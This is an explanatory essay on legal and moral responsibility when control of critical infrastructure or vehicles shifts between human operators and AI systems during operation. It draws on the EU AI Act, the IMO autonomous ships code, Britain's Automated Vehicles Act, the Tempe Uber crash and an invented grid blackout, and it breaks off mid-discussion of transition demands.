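# Who answers for control decisions when people and AI trade roles during operation

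## How control moves between people and AI, and what responsibility means

Electricity grids, railways and air traffic all depend on control rooms, where operators watch the network and act when something threatens it. Software has long helped them, but a single artificial intelligence (AI) system may now advise an operator at one moment, share decisions with the operator at another, and run part of the network alone a few minutes later. Laws, licences and job descriptions are mostly written on the assumption that it is clear before a shift begins who will take which decisions. When roles change during the shift and something goes wrong near the moment of the change, that assumption fails, and so does the usual way of deciding who must explain the decision, pay for the damage or face a penalty.

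Disputes over who answers for a control decision usually involve three parties. The *duty operator* is the person on shift who can act on the system from a control room, cockpit, ship's bridge or vehicle. The *operating organisation* is the company or agency that runs the infrastructure and holds its licence or registration. The *supplier* makes the AI system or places it on the market. A *mode* is a defined division of tasks between the duty operator and the AI, and a *handover* is a transfer of control between them while the system is running.

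### Why the division of work changes during a shift

Control often passes to an AI because a person has too little time to decide. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of grid, rail and air navigation companies, describes how grid engineers deal with congestion, which occurs when power flows exceed what the lines can safely carry. Every remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. Suppose an overheated line will disconnect itself in ten minutes, and changing a power station's output takes seven minutes to relieve it. The operator then has three minutes to choose that remedy. Engineers still search for remedies largely by hand, trying them in a simulator and drawing on experience. If the last time to decide arrives before a person could work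 through the options, there is a case for letting a faster system act.

Workload has the same effect. After an accident, railway controllers may have only minutes to reschedule trains, and a local change of route can disrupt traffic far away. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers handle, and a colleague's sudden illness can force that decision at a bad time.

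Other conditions favour returning control to the person, such as sensor failures, software defects and situations unlike anything in the data the AI learned from. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that an AI in such an unfamiliar situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They add that people also do worse in a crisis, because stress and overload narrow their attention. This makes handover awkward in principle, since a cascading failure can overload the operator, which is a reason to give the AI control, and at the same time take the AI beyond its training, which is a reason to give the operator control.

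### Three modes, and who can change them

AI4REALNET, a research project with EU and Swiss funding, has worked out a common scheme for grids, railways and air traffic. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out its three modes:

- **AI-assisted full human control.** The AI collects and combines information, draws the operator's attention to what matters and may propose courses of action. Only the operator carries an action out.
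- **Joint human-AI decision-making.** The operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. They need two-way communication so that both have a record of who is doing what, when and how.
- **Full AI-based control.** The AI performs whole functions by itself. The operator combines these functions to get a job done and ideally never has to intervene inside them. After a fault, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation at which a person can intervene in detail.

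Even the most automated mode keeps a person at the desk and returns work to them after something has gone wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also argue that no single division of tasks is best, because the right one depends on the sector and the situation.

Sharma and Pursiainen classify ways of sharing control by what the person is allowed to do. Their most useful distinction is between a system that cannot proceed without a person's approval and one that proceeds unless a person overrides it. They expect infrastructure AI to switch between modes, or to run several at once for different functions. It may then be impossible to say who controlled the grid at six o'clock, even though it is possible to say who controlled a particular circuit breaker.

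A preset rule, such as "start AI control when an overload is less than five minutes away", can trigger a change of mode. The duty operator can also make the change, the AI can make it on its own assessment of the situation, or one can propose it and the other consent. Who has to explain the change depends on how it was triggered. Somebody wrote and approved a preset rule months earlier, but nobody specifically approved a judgement the AI makes during operation.

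Whether a machine should ever take authority without asking is an old question in engineering. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked it through for a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. Let *a* be the probability that the computer correctly recognises the danger, *b* the probability that it correctly recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. If the two judgements fail independently, then

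- a warning prevents the accident with probability *a* × *b* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *a* × *b*.

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, braking never does worse than warning. With made-up values of 0.95 for *a* and *b* and 0.8 for *r*, the figures are about 72% for the warning and 90% for the brakes. However, the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one equally often in both designs, and while a needless warning irritates the driver, needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

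The same arithmetic applies in control rooms, where operators also miss or distrust alarms. The consequences of a mistake are less similar, because a needless switching action can itself cut off customers. It is also harder for control-room software to distinguish an operator who has missed the problem from one who has good reason to wait, whereas a car can directly sense whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

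Deployed systems lag behind these designs. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI decision aids in a transmission company's control room, works only in advice mode. It looks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans with evidence for and against each, so that the operator does more than accept or reject one recommendation. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores more advanced modes.

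Variable control has been studied mainly in simulators. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the AI4REALNET project up to September 2025. By then the project was developing "adjustable autonomy", in which the AI's share of the work can vary, and had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures for simulated grids, railways and airspace. Road traffic has the most developed written rules for passing control back and forth, which is why cars come up so often in a debate about infrastructure.

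### An invented example

In this invented case, a grid company uses an AI that can take control of part of its network. To return control, the AI issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the duty operator must assume control. The *transition period* that follows is the time allowed before the rules treat the operator as being in control.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | The AI enters AI control because an overload is less than five minutes away. |
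| 18:01:50 | The AI schedules a switching action. |
| 18:02:00 | The AI issues a takeover request with a 60-second transition period. |
| 18:02:50 | The duty operator accepts control. |
| 18:03:10 | The scheduled action trips a line, and 200,000 customers lose power. |

The operator accepted control with ten seconds of the transition period left. The blackout came twenty seconds later, eighty seconds after the AI had scheduled the action that caused it. These facts are not enough to determine whether the operator's screen showed the pending action, whether twenty seconds was enough to cancel it, why the AI gave up control when it did, or whether anybody broke a rule.

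### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Engineers who study how people work with machines distinguish four things that people often confuse in everyday speech. *Ability* is having the skill and the means, including time, to do something. *Authority* is permission to take an action or to override someone else's. *Control* is selecting and carrying out the actions that affect the system. *Responsibility* begins before the event, as a duty to see that things go well, and continues afterwards, when others judge how that duty was met.

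Control requires ability, and legitimate control also requires authority, but a person can have both and still do nothing. Authority can mean permission to operate the network or permission to change who operates it, and a system can have either without the other. For instance, an AI might be allowed to switch lines once in AI control mode, but only to suggest entering that mode.

In the invented case, the four did not all stay with one party throughout a single action. The AI selected the switching action while it was in control, but the action took effect after control had formally passed to the operator. The operator had authority over the network from 18:02:50. The example does not give enough facts to tell whether the operator also had the ability to prevent the blackout.

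In a sound design, responsibility does not exceed authority, and authority does not exceed ability. A person whose responsibility exceeds their authority is in a *double bind*. Suppose an operator must answer for blackouts but isn't allowed to override the AI. When only an override would prevent a blackout, the operator must take the blame for either the blackout or the unauthorized override. In the extreme case, a machine does all the work while the person keeps all the responsibility.

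In a subtler version, the person has full authority but no time to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan doubted that it was wise to blame an operator after an emergency too short for human decision, merely because the operator had full authority on paper. Their doubt applies to control rooms as well as cars. A grid operator often has minutes to respond to an emergency where a driver has seconds, but the operator also has far more to understand before acting.

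Sometimes neither the operator nor the AI takes control, or both do. If the operator believes the AI is handling a problem while the AI is set to treat the operator as in control, nobody handles it. If both act, their actions may conflict. These problems are most likely during a handover and shortly after it.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Responsibility for an outcome takes several forms, and different parties may bear them at once. *Role responsibility* comes with a post. For example, a shift supervisor has to keep the network within its limits whether or not anything goes wrong. *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the result, as a storm or an AI can. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to a regulator, a court or an employer and to face the consequences, which only people and organisations can do.

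*Liability* is a legal consequence of harm, and the tests for it vary. A civil court decides whether someone must pay compensation, and in some areas of law it can order payment from a party that did nothing wrong. A regulator checks whether a company complied with its licence and may fine the company or restrict what it does. Criminal law is the most demanding because a conviction usually requires personal fault, such as intent or gross negligence, although legislatures have created exceptions.

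So the question of who answers for the 18:03:10 blackout may have several correct answers. The operator might have to account for those twenty seconds, the company might have to compensate customers, and a prosecutor might find nobody to charge. Much disagreement about AI and responsibility comes from people discussing different kinds of responsibility.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, and he called this the *responsibility gap*. He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. On this view, neither of them is responsible, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Society must therefore either do without such machines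 or accept harms for which it can justly blame nobody.

The opening premise is the weak point, because a company that knowingly runs a machine it cannot predict has made a choice, and it can be held responsible for that choice even if it did not foresee the particular failure. The gap is also one of blame, so it need not leave victims without compensation. A legislature can make somebody pay regardless of fault.

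Changing modes can open a responsibility gap even when the AI does not learn. In the invented case, the usual conditions for blame may all be present but spread across different parties. The operator had authority at the critical moment but perhaps did not know about the pending action. The AI selected the action but is not a person. The supplier built the AI but had no part in the timing of that evening's handover, and the company may have followed a procedure that its regulator had approved. Sharma and Pursiainen see the same blurring of responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself whenever infrastructure companies delegate operational decisions to autonomous systems.

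Designers can list in advance whether the operator, the company or the supplier answers for decisions in each mode. Such a list works well when a decision and its effects fall within the same mode. At 18:03:10 they do not, so who answers depends on whether one uses the mode at the time the AI chose the action or at the time the line tripped. Adding entries would not solve this, because designers cannot foresee every sequence of modes. A list also does not help when the operator's account differs from the system's records of which mode was active.

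### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a fixed allocation of this kind. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does not forbid fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, but it does require that people can oversee a high-risk system.

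That list does not include railways or air traffic. Under the amended text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by certain sectoral laws, including the EU's rail interoperability directive. For aviation, *Article 108* (Future of Life Institute) requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation safety rules for AI safety components. A grid operator and an air traffic controller who use similar software may therefore come under different rules.

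The meaning of "safety component" has been disputed. An introductory recital of the 2024 Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but that it does not need in order to function, such as water pressure monitors. Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) objected in *Being Accountable is Smart* that this description fits power grids badly. An AI that controls voltage or frequency both protects the grid and keeps it running, so a supplier could argue that the high-risk rules do not cover it.

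In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the company that provides the system determines its intended purpose.

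Even if a supplier marketed the AI in the invented case as an optimiser of power flows, the failure test would probably still cover it, because a large blackout endangers people who depend on electricity for medical equipment or heating. The amendment resolves much of the objection that Volkova and colleagues raised, but the old recital remains alongside the new definition, which leaves some room for dispute. The classification follows the purpose of the whole system, so it does not change when the system moves from advice to AI control.

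The Act divides most of its duties between *providers* and *deployers*, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as developers and users. In the grid case, the supplier is the provider and the grid company is the deployer. The duty operator, as an employee, is neither. A company can move from one category to the other. For example, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Such changes come from redesign or relabelling, so a handover in the middle of a shift does not alter the legal roles. The Act provides for fines but has no rule on who compensates the customers.

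Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by then. If a grid company gives an AI control of its lines in the winter of 2026, the high-risk duties will not bind the company or its supplier until a year later.

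## The view that one named person answers throughout

The simplest way to deal with changing roles is to keep one person responsible throughout. The operating organisation names that person before the shift begins, and they answer for what happens whether they, the AI or both are in control, even though their work changes with the mode.

Much of the benefit of naming one person comes before anything goes wrong. Someone who knows the duty is theirs has no excuse for assuming that a colleague or the AI is dealing with an alarm. They also have a reason to ask beforehand how the AI behaves when a sensor fails, because they will have to explain the result. After an accident, victims and regulators know whom to question, even before anyone has worked out which mode was active when. Responsibility also cannot be lost during a handover, because the same person holds it throughout. Under any scheme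 that moves responsibility along with control, someone has to define the moment of transfer and then prove when it occurred.

The view gives one named person the operational duty and the duty to explain. It allows others to do some of the work and an employer or insurer to pay compensation.

### Pilots, ship's masters and reactor operators

Aviation separated command from control long before AI. The international rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft's operation "whether manipulating the controls or not", so the pilot remains answerable while a co-pilot lands the aircraft or an autopilot flies it. Under the US rule, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may also depart from other flight rules as far as the emergency requires,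 and so doesn't have to choose between obeying those rules and keeping the aircraft safe.

A ship's master holds a similar position. SOLAS, the main maritime safety treaty, forbids the owner, the operating company or anyone else to "prevent or restrict" the master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea. Masters often rely on a harbour pilot who knows the local waters far better than they do, much as a grid operator might rely on an AI. Under international watchkeeping standards, the pilot's presence does not relieve the master of the duty to keep the ship safe.

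A nuclear power station's control room is more like a grid control room, and its version of the rule is looser. Long-standing US regulations require a licensed operator to be "present at the controls at all times during the operation of the facility". A senior licensed operator directs that person's work. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. A qualified person therefore always knows what is happening, but the duty belongs to posts that several people fill, and an automatic protection system can shut the reactor down without their approval. The company holds the operating licence and, in most countries, also pays the compensation after a nuclear accident.

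It is easier to define what one person answers for on an aircraft or ship than on a power grid, because aircraft and ships have clear boundaries. A blackout can start in one company's control room and spread through the networks of several others, each with its own operator on shift. A ship's master can also refuse to leave port if they distrust the equipment, but a duty operator can hardly refuse to run the grid. A company that wants one named person for its network would have to decide which lines and which decisions that person covers, and whether they may refuse to let the AI take control.

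### Ships that change mode during a voyage

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has now applied the master's position to ships that can navigate by themselves. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships with functions that software or people in a remote operations centre can carry out. A ship may change mode between phases of a voyage, and its plan of operations should set out the procedure and criteria for each change. A human master should still be responsible for the ship "regardless of the mode of operation" and should have the means to intervene.

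The master may work on board or from the remote centre, but should be on board whenever anyone else is. Several masters may serve during one voyage, though only one at a time. Suppose a remote centre steers an uncrewed ship out of harbour, the ship navigates itself across open sea, and the centre steers again near the destination. The master stays the same through both changes of mode. If a new shift takes over at the centre mid-ocean, the master changes while the ship continues to navigate itself.

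The Code's most useful idea for other infrastructure is to keep a change of mode separate from a change of master. A change of mode follows criteria written in advance. When the master changes, the incoming master must have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation before assuming responsibility. A grid company could adopt the same separation, so that the AI never requests a takeover while it is unclear which person is in charge.

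The Code also says the responsible people should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it, with "ample time and sufficient information" to assume control. The override for navigation should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. An autonomous navigation system should not use or modify a voyage plan without the master's approval. The most demanding provision is that crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", which few control rooms could guarantee for every function at all times.

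The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that several of these principles cannot apply in practice. Either the human element leaves the core of the ship's operation, contrary to IMO's own description of the Code, or the ship may not be autonomous in the Code's sense. This objection is weaker than it appears, because the Code defines "autonomous" by what equipment can do without human intervention under specified conditions. Equipment can meet that definition while a master ashore keeps the power to step in, though whether the master will know when to do so is a harder problem.

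The Code is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation's safety committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO plans to gain practical experience with the Code, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring that version into force on 1 January 2032. The legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the Code settles neither civil nor criminal liability, although it may influence what regulators and industry consider reasonable.

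The idea is harder still to apply when a remote centre runs several ships, as it may. The Code's manning chapter allows each ship only one master at a time, but does not prevent one person from being master of several ships at once. It requires a separate staffing document for every ship, and a regulator may have to reconsider its approval when a centre adds a second vessel. The equivalent in a control room would be one duty operator who answers for several AI systems, more than one of which might need help at the same time.

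### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act also relies on people to oversee automated systems, but it does not name one person who answers for them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operating organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

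*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the supplier as handling design and the operating organisation as handling implementation. Neither article gives the duty operator a separate obligation, but the operator may still be blamed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent.

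Article 14 contains no rule for roles that change during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's "level of autonomy", but a system that moves between advice and AI control has several levels. The sensible reading is that each mode requires different measures, but the article does not state this explicitly. It also sets no transition period and does not specify who oversees whom while a takeover request is pending. The requirement for a safe stop is less helpful on a grid than in a factory, because stopping an AI that is relieving an overloaded line leaves the line overloaded.

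The omission matters because a change of mode can change a person's job. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats approving every decision and overseeing a system as separate jobs, since an overseer stands outside the normal chain of decisions. Clicking "approve" every time without real judgement does not make someone an overseer. A grid operator who moves from advice mode to AI control does become one, and needs different preparation, a different display and a different habit of attention. The roster still lists the same operator, who may be ready for only one of the two jobs.

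*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between three increasingly demanding tasks: taking over when an AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine strengths. An operator trained to respond promptly to takeover requests may therefore still miss an error that the AI has not reported. In the invented blackout, for example, the AI scheduled the fatal switching action ten seconds before it requested a takeover.

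### Approval in California and "control" in Britain

A California bill, SB 833, was stricter and would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. It covered state agencies that use AI to run, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to run this process, complete annual training and assess the AI's safety every year. The bill did not cover privately owned grid companies.

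Under an exception to the approval rule, an agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead if its oversight staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation. That exception would probably have covered the cases that matter most here, such as a grid company that gives an AI control because there is no time to approve each step. The bill would therefore have kept a person in each decision only where there was time for one.

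The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records that the state Senate passed the bill with no votes against. Industry groups led by TechNet opposed it mainly because of a section on reporting AI incidents, which the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to remove. An Assembly committee still held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the bill's deadline for agencies to comply, and it went no further that session.

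On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand, calling on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, rather than software in control rooms.

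His principle could mean two different things for a grid. If control means selecting and carrying out actions, an AI could not run any part of the network, even for the five minutes when it might do better than a person. The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is less strict. It says that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. An AI control mode with good monitoring and a working override could meet that test. Neither version specifies who should be watching, or what happens to them if they fail to step in.

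### The moral crumple zone

The main objection is that a named person is blamed for things they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Similarly, the person nearest an accident takes much of the blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisations behind it.

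One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, who were licensed as the regulations required, thought it meant that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments about the state of the reactor, they cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission that investigated found that their actions had turned a manageable fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

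Htin makes this objection to modern oversight laws in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. If a law requires a person to do something that people cannot reliably do, running the system is enough to put somebody in breach. Htin describes social workers who use risk-scoring software. They can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the score and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they follow a biased score. A grid operator could face the same choice over an AI's proposal to disconnect a district. The strength of the objection depends heavily on how often people can take over in time, which is a factual question.

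### The Tempe crash

The best-known test of the objection is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a street. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Vasquez was looking down for most of the final seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The board identified her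 failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of safety drivers among the contributing factors.

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and no Uber manager or engineer was charged. But in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

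Htin is partly right to conclude that Vasquez became a liability sponge for a badly designed system. Investigators found serious failures by both the company and the driver, but prosecutors pursued only the driver. Still, the safety board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. The stronger criticism is about why Vasquez was inattentive, because people's vigilance fades when they watch a system that usually works, and Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

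Some of this carries over to infrastructure. Control room operators work alongside colleagues and normally do more than watch a machine, but a long spell of AI control would make their job much more like Vasquez's. The legal setting differs more. After a blackout, a regulator will usually begin with the company that holds the licence, so an operator is probably more likely to lose their job than to face a criminal charge.

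### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

One prosecution cannot establish a pattern, but experiments suggest that people tend to assign blame in the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases only the second driver erred, by steering a car that was on a safe course into the pedestrian. In others both erred, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to correct the course.

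When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, may hold manufacturers less responsible than they should, so governments may need to regulate the safety of shared-control cars directly.

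A later study, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), compared human and machine drivers in situations of varying difficulty and found that participants blamed the machines *more*. Participants also blamed mistakes in simple situations more heavily than mistakes in new or complex ones. The greater blame for machines is compatible with the earlier finding of leniency, because judging a machine against a human driver differs from judging a machine that shares a car with one. The leniency seems specific to cases where human and machine share control and both make errors, which is also the most likely situation in an accident near a handover.

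*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on the crumple zone. The experiment tested whether people take a driver's reduced ability into account when assigning blame. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

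All these participants judged road accidents from short descriptions. A court or regulator would have logs, expert witnesses and more time, and employers who know the equipment may judge differently from the public. The experiments are better evidence of the pressure on a named person in the days after an accident than of how a formal inquiry would end.

### Limiting the duty to what the person could do

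Defenders of the view can accept most of this and narrow the duty. The named person would still have to explain everything that happened on the shift, but would be at fault only for failing to do what they had the information, time, authority and means to do. Vasquez would be at fault for not watching the road, but not for the software's failure to identify what it had detected. The Three Mile Island operators would not be at fault for a misleading light.

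Da Luz reaches a similar position from the ships code. He thinks the greater danger is a *capability gap*, in which someone is clearly responsible but lacks the practical power to fulfil that responsibility. He would ask whether the master had understandable information, enough time to act on it and clear lines of authority, and whether records can later show that intervention was realistically possible. He also proposes studying failed overrides and near misses during IMO's trial period, because a count of safe voyages would not show whether the master could have stepped in.

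Existing rules limit the duty only in part. The ships code requires ample time, sufficient information and a working override, but only as matters of design and staffing. The master remains responsible "at all times", and no provision lifts that responsibility if the system left the master without time or information. Article 14 likewise sets out for companies what overseers need, but it does not protect an overseer who did not get it, and neither did SB 833.

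European aviation comes closer, with a 2014 EU regulation on reporting safety incidents that adopts the principle of *just culture*. Under this principle, front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. The regulation restricts what employers may do to staff mentioned in incident reports, but national criminal law still applies. No equivalent EU-wide rule covers grid operators.

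For most other workers, the limit comes from the general law of fault. A court deciding a negligence claim asks what a reasonable person would have done in the worker's position, so it should not fault the worker for failing to do the impossible. The worker may get that protection only after years of investigation. Htin also warns that courts may reason backwards from the accident and conclude that a careful person would have prevented it, especially when nobody can explain why the AI failed.

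Limiting the named person's duty to what they could have prevented weakens the view. Someone else must answer for the rest, or nobody does, and the rest grows the longer the AI is in control and the faster it acts. The named person can still be the first to explain, but one person is no longer enough.

### The grid example

On this view, the duty operator in the invented blackout answers for the whole sequence, from when the AI took control at 18:00:00 to the loss of the line at 18:03:10, even though the operator accepted control only near the end. The regulator therefore knows at once whom to interview.

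The view also lengthens the period that the operator has to explain. If the operator became responsible only on accepting control, the inquiry would cover the last twenty seconds. An operator who was responsible throughout should have been watching when the AI scheduled the switching action at 18:01:50, so the inquiry would cover eighty seconds. This is fairer to the customers but harder on the operator, particularly if the company had told its staff that they could do other work while the AI was in control.

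Under the limited duty, whether the operator is to blame depends on their screen and controls. If the pending action was plainly visible and one command would have cancelled it, the operator has to justify not cancelling it. If the action appeared only in a log three menus deep, or if cancelling it took longer than the time available, the operator can explain what happened that evening but should not be blamed. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, hiding a pending action like this would raise the question of whether the supplier had made effective oversight possible.

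Under a rule like SB 833's, a person would have approved the switching action before it took place, unless the company had already decided that approval was too disruptive. In that case, the company's next periodic review would have come after 200,000 customers had lost power. Even a blameless and cooperative operator could not explain why the AI gave up control at 18:02:00 or why the company chose a sixty-second transition period, because only the supplier and the company, which made those choices, can account for them.

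## The view that responsibility passes with control

Another view is that responsibility should move with control. The duty operator answers for what happens while they are in control, and a company answers for what happens while the AI is. This way, nobody has to explain choices that somebody else made.

The main argument for this view is fairness. People ordinarily answer for what they did or could have prevented, and a person who is not controlling a system often neither caused its actions nor could have prevented them. Holding an operator responsible for everything the AI does is also impractical, because the operator then has to watch it all the time and the AI saves little work. A company that answers for its AI's mistakes also has a stronger reason to correct them than one whose operators take the blame.

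Responsibility can pass with control even if nobody knows beforehand when control will change, as long as people know in advance which signal starts the change, how long the person has to respond, and what happens if they don't. Pilots who share a cockpit already hand over control through a set exchange. One says "you have control", the other replies "I have control", and this settles who is flying even when neither of them planned the handover. Aviation law keeps the captain in command throughout, but a legislature could attach responsibility to the same kind of exchange, as Britain has done for cars in unusual detail.

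### The person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself, and how a person switches the self-driving feature on and off. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one is on.

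The condition about watching excludes many cases, including Rafaela Vasquez's. Her job in Tempe was to watch the road and intervene, so Uber's test car would not have been travelling "autonomously" in the Act's sense, and the Act would not have protected her.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives the person in the driving seat a new legal status. Under section 46, a person is the *user-in-charge* if an authorised feature is on and they are in the car, in a position to take control, but not controlling it. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives. For example, if the car runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the user-in-charge is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving.

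Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for all other purposes. They need a licence and must be sober. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) adds that they must stay awake and in the driving seat, though they need not keep their eyes on the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs them, but not a mobile phone. Under section 48, they remain answerable for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car parked. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions. Another provision makes it an offence to use a self-driving car whose condition was obviously dangerous when the feature came on.

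Every authorised car must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or person with general responsibility for ensuring that the car still meets the self-driving test. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations, and a public register records its name. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Department for Transport also lists fines and redress orders as possible sanctions.

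The driving offence disappears rather than passing to the company, which instead owes duties to a regulator. No court will convict the company of running a red light. Prosecutors can still charge it if it misleads regulators about safety, but the car can make a fatal error without anyone having committed a crime. Supporters of the view can accept this, because they want to put responsibility where it can prevent future accidents. People who think a road death calls for a conviction will see a responsibility gap that the legislature created deliberately.

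### How the car hands control back

British law calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. Where a car must be able to issue one, section 7 obliges the government to set requirements that secure five things, as far as reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who could lawfully be the user-in-charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive the request.
- The transition period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control.
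- The car goes on driving itself safely and legally until the period ends.
- The car gives a further alert when the period ends.
- The car copes safely if the person has not taken control by then.

Under section 48(1), the immunity does not cover acts that take place after a valid request has been made and the transition period has ended, even if the person ignored the request. Section 48(2) makes an exception if the harm results from the car's failure to cope safely with a person who has not responded.

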